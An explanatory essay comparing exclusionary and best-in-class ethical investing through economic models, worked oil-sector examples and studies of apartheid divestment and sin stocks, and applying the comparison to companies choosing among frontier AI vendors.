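# Best-in-class versus exclusionary screening in ethical investing, and what the comparison shows about choosing AI vendors

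## The two investment strategies and the matching choice for AI buyers

Ethical investing, also known as responsible or sustainable investing, means choosing what to own or lend to partly by its effect on people outside the deal. Economists call these harms or benefits externalities. Smoke from a power station, for example, harms its neighbors. Investors who want to reduce a harm have long disagreed about what to do with the industry that causes it. Some refuse to own any of its firms, while others own the least harmful ones and hope that the rest will want to catch up.

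Companies that buy artificial intelligence now face a similar choice. A buyer who worries about the technology's dangers can buy from the developer it judges safest or from none at all. AI buyers have almost no experience or research to guide this choice, but investors have decades of both, so it is worth asking how much of the evidence from investing applies to buying AI.

### Four strategies in a sector of four firms

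Exclusion (also called exclusionary or negative screening) means refusing to hold, lend to or buy from any firm in a prohibited industry or activity, however the firm behaves. Best-in-class investing means choosing the firms that score best within their own industry, even if that industry is harmful. Tilting means holding less of a harmful industry overall but still holding firms in it that have reformed. Engagement, which economists also call voice, means using votes, talks or contract demands to change a firm while remaining its owner or customer.

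An invented oil sector shows how these differ. Its four firms, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each pump 10 million barrels a year. For every barrel, Alder releases 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide, Birch 30, Cedar 40 and Dogwood 50. Alder used to release 50 as well, and got down to 20 by paying to stop burning off its waste gas. Birch has done nothing to cut its emissions, which are lower than Cedar's and Dogwood's because its oil is easy to reach. An ordinary index fund with $100 to invest in oil would put $25 into each firm.

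| Strategy | Alder (20 kg, reformed) | Birch (30 kg) | Cedar (40 kg) | Dogwood (50 kg) | Total in oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 | $100 |
| Exclusion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best-in-class | $50 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Tilting | $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| Engagement | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 | $100, plus votes and talks |

The best-in-class investor buys by rank, so it includes Birch, which ranks well because of its geology. The tilting investor leaves Birch out and buys only firms that take what economists call corrective action, a costly step that reduces the harm done by a firm in a harmful industry. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) studies a conditional strategy of this kind. In a plain-language summary, Edmans and colleagues use "best-in-class" to mean firms that take corrective action, which is narrower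 than what most fund managers mean by it. So if "best-in-class" works better than exclusion in an economic model, the result may not hold for a fund that simply buys the top half of a ranking.

Fund managers have an agreed minimum for best-in-class screening. In 2023, the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor body, agreed on common definitions with the CFA Institute, which trains investment professionals, and the Global Sustainable Investment Alliance. Under these definitions, a screen is best-in-class only if it requires firms to rank better than the median or perform better than the average among their peers. The median in the oil sector is 35 kilograms, so Alder and Birch pass.

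That standard is relative, so if all four firms doubled their emissions, the best-in-class portfolio would not change. If Cedar cut its emissions to 25 kilograms a barrel, Birch would drop out even if its own emissions had not risen. An absolute standard, such as 15 kilograms a barrel, avoids both problems. No firm meets it today, so for now the portfolio would be the same as under exclusion, but a firm could still qualify by cutting its emissions.

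Fund managers use these labels loosely. PRI gives the example of a screen that keeps firms with above-average environmental scores, which a manager could truthfully call exclusionary, positive or best-in-class. Investors can also combine strategies. A best-in-class investor can vote its Alder shares, which an investor who has sold them all can no longer do.

### From Quaker discipline to ratings

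Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, trace responsible investing back at least to 1758, when the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the governing assembly of the region's Quakers, ruled against slaveholding. They describe the rule as an order to cease and desist, but the minute the meeting adopted was somewhat milder. The meeting urged members to free the people they held, and it barred anyone who went on importing, buying or selling slaves from taking part in church business or giving to the church's poor relief. It waited until 1776 to tell local congregations to disown members who refused to free their slaves.

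In between, the meeting put a great deal of effort into persuading slaveholding members. It appointed the preacher John Woolman and others to visit them at home, and according to Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958), no slaveholder remained among the members about twenty years later. The minute gave the purpose of the visits as "obtaining that purity which it is evidently our duty to press after". As Broccardo and colleagues point out, the Quakers thought slaveholding was wrong in itself, whatever the consequences of giving it up, and many exclusion policies still reflect that thinking.

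Investment funds came much later. Wharton's *Moving ESG Investing From Values to Value*, a business-school primer from 2025, mentions a mutual fund founded in 1928 that excluded tobacco, alcohol and gambling. The idea spread with the campaigns against the Vietnam War and South African apartheid. Two Methodist ministers, Luther Tyson and Jack Corbett, started the Pax World Fund in 1971 to keep church money out of the war. According to Impax's *50 years of sustainable investing*, they began by excluding makers of napalm, Agent Orange and other weapons, then realized the same method would work for anything else they thought unfit for a church to own, and added tobacco, polluters, alcohol and gambling.

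In the 1980s, Time magazine reported that Pax World would own a company doing business in South Africa only if it supplied food or medicine. Social-investment funds were small at the time. The six largest together held $102 million in 1982 and $450 million a few years later.

Comparison within industries is nearly as old. The Dreyfus Third Century Fund opened in March 1972, and a fund list in the magazine Rain described it as buying companies that did well on social criteria "relative to other companies in the same industry". The fund also used other methods. According to Dreyfus' *Prospectus* (2003), the managers looked for a "negative pattern of conduct" on the environment, worker safety, consumer protection and equal opportunity, which is closer to setting a minimum standard than to ranking companies, and they would not invest in tobacco manufacturers.

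Data made ranking practical on a large scale. Morningstar recounts that in 1972 the journalist Milton Moskowitz was compiling a list of "socially responsible stocks" himself. In 1990 the research firm Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini & Co. launched a stock index of companies that had passed several social screens. Rating agencies then began to score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters and sell the scores. An investor could now, in Wharton's example, buy more of a highly rated oil company and less of its low-rated peers, whereas an excluder would drop oil and gas altogether. Edmans and colleagues report that 4,375 investors representing $121 trillion had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment by the end of 2021, up from 63 investors with $6.5 trillion in 2006.

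### A clean portfolio and a real-world effect

Suppose an investor owns $25 of Dogwood and sells it to a pension fund. The investor's portfolio is cleaner, but so far Dogwood's emissions haven't changed. The company still pumps 10 million barrels at 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide each, which comes to 500,000 metric tons a year.

Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues (2020) built their review of the research, *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?*, around this gap. They distinguish company impact, the change a company's activities make in the world, from investor impact, the change an investor makes in company impact. Either kind of impact must be a change in a specific, measurable outcome, relative to a baseline, that would not have happened otherwise. A fund full of model companies may therefore have no investor impact, because its companies would have behaved just as well under other owners,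 while a fund that pushes mediocre companies to improve may have a lot.

Their arithmetic is simple and useful. Company impact is the level of activity, A, times its quality, q, meaning the good or harm done per unit. For small changes, an investor's impact is then roughly

q × (change in A) + A × (change in q).

In their example, a solar panel maker sells 10,000 panels a year, and each avoids three tons of carbon emissions, for a total of 30,000 tons. An investor can raise that total by 3,000 tons by financing 10% more panels, or by getting the firm to recycle old ones so that each panel avoids 10% more.

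The signs are reversed for an oil firm. If higher financing costs made Dogwood pump 10% less oil, its emissions would fall by 50,000 tons. They would fall by the same amount if its owners got it to cut emissions per barrel by 10%. Exclusion aims to reduce output (A), while tilting and engagement aim to reduce emissions per barrel (q). But reducing q can also lead to a higher A. If Dogwood cut its emissions to 45 kilograms a barrel, attracted new investors as a result, and used their money to pump 12 million barrels, it would release 540,000 tons, up from 500,000 before the reform. Edmans and colleagues focus on this trade-off, in which conditional investment rewards reform but also helps the firm expand.

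Whether selling a share changes A depends on who receives the money. In the primary market, a firm sells new shares or bonds and receives the buyer's money. In the secondary market, which includes nearly all everyday stock trading, the money goes to the previous holder instead. An investor therefore withholds money from Dogwood by refusing to buy its new bonds, but not by selling its old shares.

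The sale may still affect the firm indirectly, through its share price. Edmans and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A lower share price means the firm raises less money the next time it sells shares. Managers also usually care about the share price because a low one can get them fired or invite a takeover, so a price that moves with the firm's conduct can reward or punish them even when the firm isn't raising money.

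The first of these works through the cost of capital, the return a firm must offer investors and lenders to obtain money. Small differences in this cost are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If Dogwood has to pay 5.06% instead of 5% on a $100 million bond, the difference is six basis points, or $60,000 a year. Two studies in the review by Kölbel and colleagues compared green bonds, which finance environmental projects, with similar ordinary bonds. Baker and colleagues found an advantage of six basis points for green bonds, and Zerbib found an advantage of two. Differences this small seem unlikely to decide whether a large company drills a well.

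Such effects stay small because of substitution, in which other investors, lenders or customers replace those who leave. Dogwood's profits haven't changed, so if ethical investors push its share price down, other investors get a bargain. Substitution is usually incomplete because these new investors want a little extra return for holding more oil shares than a well-diversified portfolio would contain. Estimates of the remaining effect on price vary a lot. In the figures Kölbel and colleagues collected, a 10% drop in demand for a share lowers its price by 1 to 2% in some studies and by 7 to 10% in others.

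### Three channels and the evidence for each

Kölbel and colleagues sorted 64 academic works by the channel through which an investor might change a company: engagement, capital allocation and indirect effects.

Engagement came out best. Five studies counted how often companies did what shareholders asked, and success rates ranged from 18% (2,152 requests between 1999 and 2009) to 60% (847 requests between 2005 and 2014). Companies agreed most often to requests about governance, then social matters, then the environment, probably because environmental changes cost more. Requests succeeded more often when they came from investors with larger stakes or from groups led by an investor from the company's own country, and when the company had agreed to a request before. Two of the studies also found that the targeted companies' ESG ratings rose afterwards, which suggests that the successes didn't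 exist only in the engagers' own records.

These rates are an imperfect measure of impact. A request to publish a policy counts the same as a request to close a plant, which Kölbel and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. Some companies may also have agreed to things they were about to do anyway, which would not be impact by the review's definition. Kölbel and colleagues expect engagement to bring incremental improvements rather than transformation.

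Kölbel and colleagues found only partial support for capital allocation, the channel to which both exclusion and best-in-class belong. They found evidence that investors' ethical preferences can move prices, and separate evidence that cheaper finance helps some firms grow. But they found no study that followed the whole chain from screening, through prices, to a change in what companies did.

The evidence on company growth also suggests that most ethical money is invested where it has little effect. A lack of finance constrains small and young firms, especially in poorer countries with weak financial markets. Share prices seem to have little effect on how much large, long-listed companies invest, yet more than 80% of sustainable assets were in listed companies.

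Kölbel and colleagues argue in their review that investors who exclude a whole industry give its firms hardly any reason to improve, since no improvement would get them back in. Dogwood could cut its emissions to 10 kilograms a barrel and an investor who excludes oil would still not buy. The review recommends that investors instead screen for a few specific practices that companies can adopt cheaply, announce them clearly, and get many other investors to apply the same test to both shares and bonds. Best-in-class investors follow this advice only in part, because rating agencies disagree about which companies are best. A company that one agency ranks high and another ranks low gets no clear signal about what to fix. Kölbel and colleagues also grant that an investor who only wants holdings that match its morals can exclude an industry without contradiction, whether or not doing so changes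 how companies behave.

Indirect effects work through third parties. Divestment might stigmatize an industry, so that graduates avoid working there or politicians find it easier to regulate. Inclusion in a fund might act as an endorsement, published ratings might shame laggards, and one investor's example might bring in others. The review found no studies that tested stigma or example-setting, and only fragmentary evidence on endorsement and shaming. It stresses that this is a gap in the research, not a sign that the effects are absent. This matters a good deal for exclusion, because many of its defenders rely on stigma and expect little from the cost of capital.

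The 2020 review focuses mostly on stock markets, where data are easiest to get, and barely covers bank lending. Later research covers some of what it left out, and the following sections discuss that work.

### The choice in front of an AI buyer

The AI version needs one more term. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are examples. Suppose a firm has a fixed sum to spend on AI this year. It can:

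- buy from the frontier lab it judges safest;
- buy from any lab, going by price and quality as it would with other supplies;
- buy from none, and spend the money on something else.

Buying from the safest lab corresponds to best-in-class investing, buying from none to exclusion, and buying from any lab, regardless of safety, to holding an index fund. A firm would be tilting if it cut its AI spending and gave the rest to a lab that had made a costly safety improvement. Any buyer can also engage, for example by making outside safety testing a condition of the contract, though it has no shareholder votes to back this up. The parallel also appears in economic theory, where Broccardo and colleagues analyze shareholder divestment and customer boycotts as two forms of exit and find that selfish buyers partly undo both. A purchase differs from most share trades in that the money goes directly to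 the lab.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an extra $1 million of revenue leads the safest lab to cause 2 units of expected harm to outsiders and a typical lab to cause 4. Spending $1 million at the safest lab then causes 2 units less expected harm than spending it at a typical lab, and 2 units more than buying from no lab. So a buyer can be right that its supplier is the best available and still add to the harm. If other customers would offset nine-tenths of any change in the buyer's spending, both differences shrink to 0.2 units.

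Buying from the safest lab could still be better than buying from none. The prospect of such contracts might lead that lab, or a rival that wants the next one, to take corrective action that does more good than the lab's extra revenue does harm. The 2 might also have the wrong sign, because a lab that spends part of its income on safety research, or keeps a more careless competitor out of the lead, may do outsiders more good than harm with an extra million. Someone who believes the labs are racing one another towards systems that none of them can control will think both numbers are large and nearly equal, in which case the choice of supplier matters much less than the choice to buy.

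To choose by effect, then, a buyer would need at least a rough idea of:

- how much of its spending is really extra revenue for the lab, and how much another customer would have supplied;
- what the lab does with extra revenue, whether that is training larger models, making existing ones safer, or paying its investors;
- whether the lab can tell why it won or lost the contract, how many other buyers apply the same test, and whether passing it costs the lab less than the business is worth;
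- how the other labs respond.

It would also need a safety measure it can trust, and it would need to decide what score is good enough, because some lab will always rank first even if none is safe enough. In the same way, Alder and Birch would still top the oil sector if all four firms doubled their emissions.

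## What economic models predict for exclusion and for rewarding the best firms

Economists have modeled what would happen when ethical investors leave an industry, and what would change if they offered to return once it improved. In the main models, every share must have an owner, so when some investors sell, the price falls until others are willing to buy.

### How shunning a firm could make it reform

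Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, followed this mechanism through a whole market, which by their account nobody had done before. Their argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose Dogwood, the dirtiest firm in the oil sector described earlier, will on average be worth $1,090 million in a year's time, but could turn out to be worth far more or far less. Investors dislike that uncertainty, so they will pay only $1,000 million for the firm today. The other $90 million is their reward for bearing the risk. (The example ignores interest.)

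Now investors with a tenth of all the money decide not to own polluters. They sell, and the remaining investors have to hold all of Dogwood. Each bears a ninth more of its risk than before and wants a ninth more reward. The total reward rises to $100 million, so the firm's price falls to $990 million.

Dogwood could win the green investors back by cleaning up, at a cost of $20 million. Everyone would share the risk again, and the firm's price would be $1,090 million minus the $20 million cost and a $90 million reward for risk, or $980 million. The price is $990 million if Dogwood doesn't clean up, so a manager who wants the highest share price does nothing. But if the green investors had a quarter of the money, the others would each have to hold a third more of Dogwood than if everyone shared the risk. They would want a reward of $120 million, and the price would fall to $970 million. Cleaning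 up would then raise the price by $10 million, so the manager would do it.

A small group of green investors may therefore prompt no reform, while a larger group prompts a lot. In *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, realistic parameter values imply that green investors must make up more than 20% of the market before any polluter reforms. At the time, they held at most 10% of funds.

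The green investors in the 2001 model automatically buy a polluter that has reformed, as Edmans and colleagues point out in the November 2024 version of *Socially Responsible Divestment*. A strict excluder would still refuse to, so the model doesn't describe strict exclusion, although Heinkel and his co-authors call it exclusionary investing. If a quarter of the money stayed away from Dogwood for good, spending $20 million on a cleanup would only lower its price further, from $970 million to $950 million. All the pressure on Dogwood to reform in this model therefore comes from the green investors' willingness to buy its shares again. Strict exclusion can still have a separate effect, by raising Dogwood's cost of capital and slowing its growth.

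### How large the penalty is

The Dogwood example overstates that second effect because it treats Dogwood's risk as unrelated to anything else in investors' portfolios. In the example, when a tenth of the money leaves, the other investors' expected return rises from 9% to about 10.1%. In a real market, an investor who buys more Dogwood can sell some other shares that rise and fall with it and end up with almost the same overall risk, so they need only a small discount to buy.

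Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The impact of impact investing*, estimated how small. They compared a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some refuse to hold "dirty" shares, and found that the change in the cost of capital is approximately:

market risk premium × (socially conscious wealth ÷ other wealth) × targeted share of the market × (1 − correlation²)

The market risk premium is the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe assets. The second term measures how much the excluders leave for each dollar held by the remaining investors to absorb, and the third measures the share of the market the excluders are leaving. The correlation is between the returns of the targeted firms and the other firms. If it were 1, the two groups would be perfect substitutes, and exclusion would not affect the cost of capital.

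In slides from October 2023, Berk and van Binsbergen used these inputs:

- a market risk premium of 6%, based on past returns;
- 2% of wealth held by socially conscious investors, which is the share of mutual fund money in ESG funds, so the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204;
- a targeted share of 27%, which is the part of a broad US share index, by value, that the index company FTSE left out of its ethical version;
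- a correlation of 0.93, so the last term is 1 − 0.865, or 0.135.

The product of these figures is about 0.44 basis points, or roughly $4,400 a year on $100 million of capital. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that an effect this small doesn't meaningfully change what firms invest in.

Other inputs give larger results, though most are still small. Industry groups that represent impact investors give the highest estimates of socially conscious wealth, around 33%, and with that figure Berk and van Binsbergen get 10.6 basis points. If they instead count as dirty only the stocks that no socially conscious mutual fund holds, the targeted share falls to 18% and the correlation to 0.8, which gives 0.79 basis points. With the 20% threshold from the 2001 model and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives about 5.5 basis points.

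Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that about 84% of investors would have to exclude the dirty firms to produce a change of one percentage point. The short formula, an approximation, gives 82%.

The effect is small largely because ethical investors hold so little of the wealth. Even if dirty and clean shares were uncorrelated, investors with 2% of wealth would move the cost of capital by only about 3.3 basis points. With 33% of wealth and no correlation, the effect would be about 80 basis points, which could well change what firms build. The correlation is high partly because the target is broad. A group of firms that makes up more than a quarter of the US market naturally moves with the rest of it, whereas a narrow industry such as coal may not. But other investors can also absorb a narrow industry's shares more easily. If the industry made up 2% of the market and had a correlation of 0.5,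 the formula would give an effect of 0.18 basis points, or about 0.7 if its shares were twice as volatile as the market.

The model's more doubtful assumption is that the remaining investors are so flexible. They all weigh risk against return in the same way, and nothing stops them from buying as many of the dirty firms' shares as they like. Many real funds follow an index or have limits on what they can hold. The larger of the price effects that Kölbel and colleagues collected suggest that other investors are often less willing to step in than the model assumes. Edmans and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Zerbib in which investors required an extra 2.79% a year to hold excluded shares. That is more than 600 times the 0.44 basis points, and it's hard to see how both could describe the same market. Berk and van Binsbergen's own test, which used changes in the membership of FTSE's ethical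 index, found no detectable effect, but being left out of one index is much milder than being shunned by a whole class of investors.

The formula covers only the cost of capital, so it leaves out effects such as stigma and managers' personal reasons for caring about the share price. Even so, in their January 2024 abstract, Berk and van Binsbergen advise socially conscious investors to buy shares in the firms they object to and use their rights of control to change those firms. Investors who sell pass those rights to someone who probably cares less about the harm.

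### Paying a firm to clean up

Edmans and colleagues deliberately start from assumptions that favor exclusion. In the July 2023 version of their model, one investor is large enough to move the share price and cares only about reducing harm. Everyone else wants profit and dislikes risk. The large investor first announces a strategy, and the firm's manager then decides whether to take a corrective action. Finally, the firm sells new shares at the market price to pay for an expansion. Harm grows with the size of the firm, and no corrective action can remove it entirely.

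Buying the shares therefore involves a trade-off between rewarding reform and helping a harmful firm grow. In a summary of the 2022 version, Edmans and colleagues compare exclusion to paying a manager a flat salary, which is cheap but gives the manager no reason to do better.

The example of Cedar, another oil firm, shows when each strategy works better. Its existing business is worth $1,000 million on average. It has 100 million shares and will sell 25 million more to pay for an expansion, which will double the money put into it. Every $1 million of business does one unit of harm. Cedar can clean up by giving up $50 million of profits. Its manager cares only about the long-run value of a share.

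If the ethical investor excludes Cedar, the others have to hold all 125 million shares. They expect each share to be worth $12 eventually, but they pay only $10 because of the risk. Cedar raises $250 million and turns it into $500 million, becoming a $1,500 million business that does 1,500 units of harm. It has no reason to clean up, since that would attract no new buyers and would cut the long-run value of a share to $11.33.

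Suppose the investor instead promises to buy half of the shares if Cedar cleans up and none if it doesn't. The other investors would then bear only half the risk, so the price would be $11. Cedar would raise $275 million, and the extra $25 million would grow into $50 million, exactly the cost of the cleanup. A share would still be worth $12 in the long run, so the manager would lose nothing by agreeing. But the business would be $50 million larger, and whether the cleanup justifies that growth depends on how well it works.

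| Strategy | Cedar's business | Cut in harm per $1 million | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | $1,500 million | None | 1,500 |
| Conditional purchase, effective cleanup | $1,550 million | 20% | 1,240 |
| Conditional purchase, weak cleanup | $1,550 million | 2% | 1,519 |

The conditional purchase beats exclusion if the cleanup reduces harm per dollar of business by more than about 3.2% (50 ÷ 1,550). Other numbers would also give a low threshold. An investor who cares only about harm buys just enough shares to make up for what the cleanup costs the firm. In the equations of the July 2023 version, this means the firm's extra growth is never larger than that cost. Exclusion is therefore better only when the cleanup costs a sizeable part of the firm and removes hardly any of the harm. Edmans and colleagues suggest that this may be true of makers of controversial weapons, because their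 products are difficult to make less harmful. They think oil and gas companies are better candidates for conditional investment because these companies can develop clean energy.

The size of the purchase is a bigger obstacle. To get Cedar to give up $50 million, the investor has to spend $687.5 million on half the company. The investment is profitable on average, since shares bought at $11 should end up worth $12, but few investors could make one that large. If the investor promised to buy only a quarter of the shares, the cleanup would still leave Cedar's owners worse off, so the manager would reject the offer and the harm would stay at 1,500. A fund that owns 1% of Cedar can't use this strategy unless many other investors apply the same test.

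The purchase can be smaller if the manager cares about today's share price. If that were all Cedar's manager cared about, buying a fifth of the shares would be enough. The price would stay at $10, and the firm wouldn't grow any more than under exclusion. Short-sighted managers, whom critics of the stock market usually complain about, are easier to influence in this model. Pay can have the opposite effect, though, because a manager who receives a fixed dollar amount of shares gets more of them when the price is low, as Edmans and colleagues note in a survey of related work.

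Edmans and colleagues also consider a large trader who cares only about profit and buys half of whatever shares the ethical investor leaves. This trader weakens both strategies. Under exclusion, Cedar's share price would be $11.67 instead of $10, and Cedar would raise about $292 million for its expansion. The conditional investor would have to promise to buy every Cedar share instead of half. The effect on exclusion is slightly larger, because exclusion leaves more shares for the trader to buy. The standard objection to exclusion, that somebody else will buy the shares, therefore also applies to conditional investment, although in this model the trader's presence favors conditional investment overall.

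The model has only one firm, so it contains no ranking. Edmans and colleagues say that if there were several, the best in class would be those with "the greatest decline in externalities". This is the narrow sense of "best in class" described earlier, which covers Alder but not Birch.

### Who can see the cleanup

In Cedar's case, everyone could see whether the firm had cleaned up. In practice, investors often have to rely on ESG ratings, which are sometimes wrong. If Cedar cleans up but its rating stays low, it pays for the cleanup and gets no reward. The investor has to make up for that risk by promising to buy more shares whenever the rating is good, and the extra purchases help the firm grow.

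In the November 2024 version, the investor has to promise a purchase proportional to 1 ÷ (2τ − 1), where τ is the probability that the rating is right. A rating that is right 90% of the time requires a purchase 1.25 times as large as an almost perfect rating does, and one that is right 75% of the time requires a purchase twice as large. If the rating is no better than a coin toss, no promise is large enough. Exclusion looks better as ratings get worse, because an excluder doesn't need to know what the firm has done.

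An investor that did its own research instead would sometimes buy a firm that had cleaned up but still had a bad rating, and to everyone else this would look like greenwashing. In a blog post on the early version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues argue that investors who fear this accusation will follow the ratings instead of doing research, or will give up on conditional investment altogether. They blame clients and campaigners who judge a fund by whether it holds any brown firms. In the abstract of the first version, from 2022, they made the stronger claim that an investor is unable to tilt if the market can't see the corrective action, even if the investor knows about it. By July 2023 they had softened this to say that the investor might not tilt.

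In the 2023 and 2024 versions of their paper, Edmans and colleagues presented the model as showing a new benefit of disclosure. In their newest abstract, which is undated, they say that greater disclosure can also backfire. When investors can see a cleanup clearly, they can also see that the firm will earn less, so the share price falls. The firm then raises less money, and the manager has less reason to clean up.

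The November 2024 equations already imply something like this. With Cedar's original numbers, if the cleanup is fully public, the investor has to promise to buy 50% of the shares. If other investors see only a rating that is right 90% of the time, 37.5% is enough. They can't tell from the rating what Cedar has done, so they price its shares according to what they expect it to have done. A manager who cleans up still gives up the future profits, but the share price doesn't immediately fall by that amount. At 75% accuracy this advantage disappears, and the investor has to promise to buy 60%.

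So the most useful level of disclosure may be high but incomplete. Firms may also have their own reasons to be vague. When Edmans and colleagues let the manager in their model choose how much to disclose, the manager reveals just enough to persuade the investor to offer a conditional deal. If the signal is noisier, the investor has to promise a larger purchase, which benefits the firm.

### Promises that an investor may not keep

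Cedar's manager also has to believe that the investor will buy the shares after the cleanup. Once Cedar has cleaned up, an investor who cares only about harm no longer has a reason to buy, because buying would only help Cedar grow. A manager who expects this won't clean up.

Edmans and colleagues treated the case of an investor who cannot commit to future trades as an extension of their model in July 2023, gave it its own section in November 2024, and made it the starting point in their newest abstract. They find that firms reform only when the investor is moderately concerned about harm. An investor who cares too little will buy the shares whether or not the firm reforms, and one who cares too much won't buy them in either case.

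As an example using the November 2024 equations, suppose that cleaning up costs Cedar only $10 million and halves its harm per dollar of business. The manager will then clean up if doing so leads the investor to buy an extra 10% of the shares. The investor buys the amount it prefers after seeing what Cedar has done, without promising anything in advance.

| Profit the investor would give up to avoid one unit of harm | Stake if Cedar cleans up | Stake if it doesn't | Does Cedar clean up? | Total harm |
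|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | No | 1,583 |
| $1.5 million | 25% | 0% | Yes | 768 |
| $3 million | 0% | 0% | No | 1,500 |

The investor in the middle row wants to profit from Cedar's shares but dislikes the harm its growth would cause. Cleaning up halves that harm, which makes the investor willing to buy, and the manager can count on that purchase. In this example, any investor who would give up between $0.6 million and $2.4 million to avoid each unit of harm gets the same reform. The most concerned investor's case results in almost twice as much harm as the moderate investor's, even though the most concerned investor holds no Cedar shares.

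If the cleanup cost the original $50 million, no investor could get Cedar to reform in this way, because the reward would have to be an extra 50% of the shares. An investor who cares only about profit buys that many whether or not Cedar cleans up, and anyone who cares about harm buys fewer.

The surprising result that more concern can lead to more harm arises only when the investor can't make a binding promise. When Edmans and colleagues assume that the investor can, total harm always rises with the investor's interest in profit. So it matters whether real investors can bind themselves, and some probably can. A fund can write a conditional strategy into its mandate, as the UBS Sustainable Improvers fund does, and then risks losing clients if it departs from that strategy. The UK's financial regulator also has a label for funds that invest in improving companies, and it has made funds drop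 labels for not following their stated strategy. But funds can change their holdings just before they have to report them, and a manager who is about to retire may not worry much about reputation.

The model also has only one round of trading, so Cedar's investor has less reason to keep its word than an investor who expects to make similar offers to other firms, or to the same firm next year. Large funds trade for decades, so the no-commitment result gives this incentive too little weight. The paper was also still under revision for the *Journal of Accounting Research* in February 2026, according to Schneemeier's CV.

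### Other ways of rewarding reform

In other models, funds reward reform differently, and some of the results are less favorable. Edmans and colleagues describe a model by Landier and Lovo in which a fund sets an absolute limit on harm and won't finance any firm that exceeds it. Firms may stay under the limit to keep their access to its financing. In that model, excluding the whole industry has no effect on harm unless the fund is very large.

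Rewards can also lead firms to delay reform. *The Pace of Change* (Gupta, Kopytov and Starmans, 2026) models responsible investors who buy whole firms in private markets and then clean them up. These investors value dirty firms because there is so much to improve, so current owners who expect to gain from selling a firm while it is still dirty have less reason to reduce the harm themselves. Reform may then come later than it would have without any responsible investors. The investors in this model pay for the chance to reform a firm, whereas those in *Socially Responsible Divestment* pay only after the firm has reformed, so it seems to matter a good deal whether a buyer rewards the potential for reform or reform itself.

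The two strategies may depend on each other. *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?* (Voss, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) models funds that avoid dirty firms alongside "impact" funds that pay to clean them up. In a single-period version, impact funds can't survive, because other shareholders benefit from their work without sharing the cost. Over several periods they can, as long as exclusion funds also exist, because impact funds can then profit by buying dirty firms and cleaning them up.

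## Exclusion in share markets: apartheid, tobacco and fossil fuels

These models predict that share prices fall when ethical investors sell. Economists have looked for this effect in real markets, starting with the campaign against apartheid. There is now some evidence on stigma too.

### The boycott of South Africa

From the 1970s until apartheid ended in the early 1990s, many American universities, churches and pension funds sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Cities, states and eventually Congress passed laws against doing business there. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan measured the financial effects of the boycott in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), and called it the most important of its kind up to that time.

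They looked at how prices reacted to announcements, a method known as an event study. Suppose the market rises 1% on the day a big pension fund says it will sell its shares in a bank, and the bank's shares, which normally move with the market, rise only 0.2%. The difference of 0.8 percentage points counts as the effect of the announcement. Averaging over many announcements removes most of the influence of unrelated news.

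Teoh and colleagues studied announcements of pressure from legislators and shareholders, and companies' announcements that they were leaving South Africa. They found hardly any effect on the banks and corporations that operated there or on South Africa's own financial markets. They argue that the companies did too little business in the country for it to matter. If a firm worth $10 billion earned 1% of its profits in South Africa, losing all of that business would have cut its value by about $100 million, or 1%, which is as much as large companies' shares often move in a day.

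Substitution probably played a part too, since many other investors were willing to own shares in large American companies. There is weak evidence that institutions bought more of a company's shares after it left South Africa. That resembles the model by Heinkel and his co-authors, in which ethical investors return when a company reforms, but here their return had little visible effect on the share price.

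Still, many companies left South Africa. They may have left because of the campaign, or because the country's economy was weak and its politics were violent, and we can't tell which from share prices. A manager might also give in to protesters, customers or city governments long before the share price falls.

Political effects are even harder to measure with an event study. In 1986, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which banned new American investment in South Africa. If years of campus protests helped build support for that law, the divestment campaign had a real effect, but there was no single date on which share prices could react to it. Investors may also have expected the law and adjusted prices before it passed. The results of Teoh and colleagues are good evidence that the boycott didn't cost shareholders much. They provide little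 evidence about whether it helped bring about sanctions, and none about whether sanctions helped end apartheid.

### Do shunned shares earn more?

Shunning should have a clearer effect on tobacco companies, because tobacco is most or all of what they sell, whereas South Africa was a small part of each company's business. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, examined American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, whose shares investors call "sin stocks". They identified 193 such companies between 1926 and 2006, only 56 of which had listed shares in 2006.

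They first checked who owned the shares. Institutions held about 23% of the average sin company, compared with 28% of similar companies in industries such as food and hotels. The gap came from institutions that answer to the public or to many members, such as pension plans and universities. Mutual funds and hedge funds held as much of sin companies as of other companies, which suggests that some professional investors were willing to buy what others avoided.

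Other investors didn't buy enough sin stocks to close the price gap. After adjusting for other company characteristics, Hong and Kacperczyk found that these stocks were 15 to 20% cheaper relative to measures such as book value and earnings. From 1965 to 2006, they also earned about 26 basis points a month more than comparable shares, or roughly 3% a year. Without tobacco, the figure was 21 basis points a month. In Canada and seven large European markets, sin stocks beat other shares by about 2.5% a year, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

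A high return for shareholders can mean expensive capital for the company. Suppose investors expect each Dogwood share to pay $8 a year forever. If they want an 8% return, they will pay $100 a share. If ethical investors leave and the remaining investors want 10%, they will pay only $80. To raise $100 million, Dogwood must now sell 1.25 million new shares instead of 1 million, and a well that would earn 9% a year is no longer worth drilling. The 20% lower price and two-point higher return in this example are close to what Hong and Kacperczyk found.

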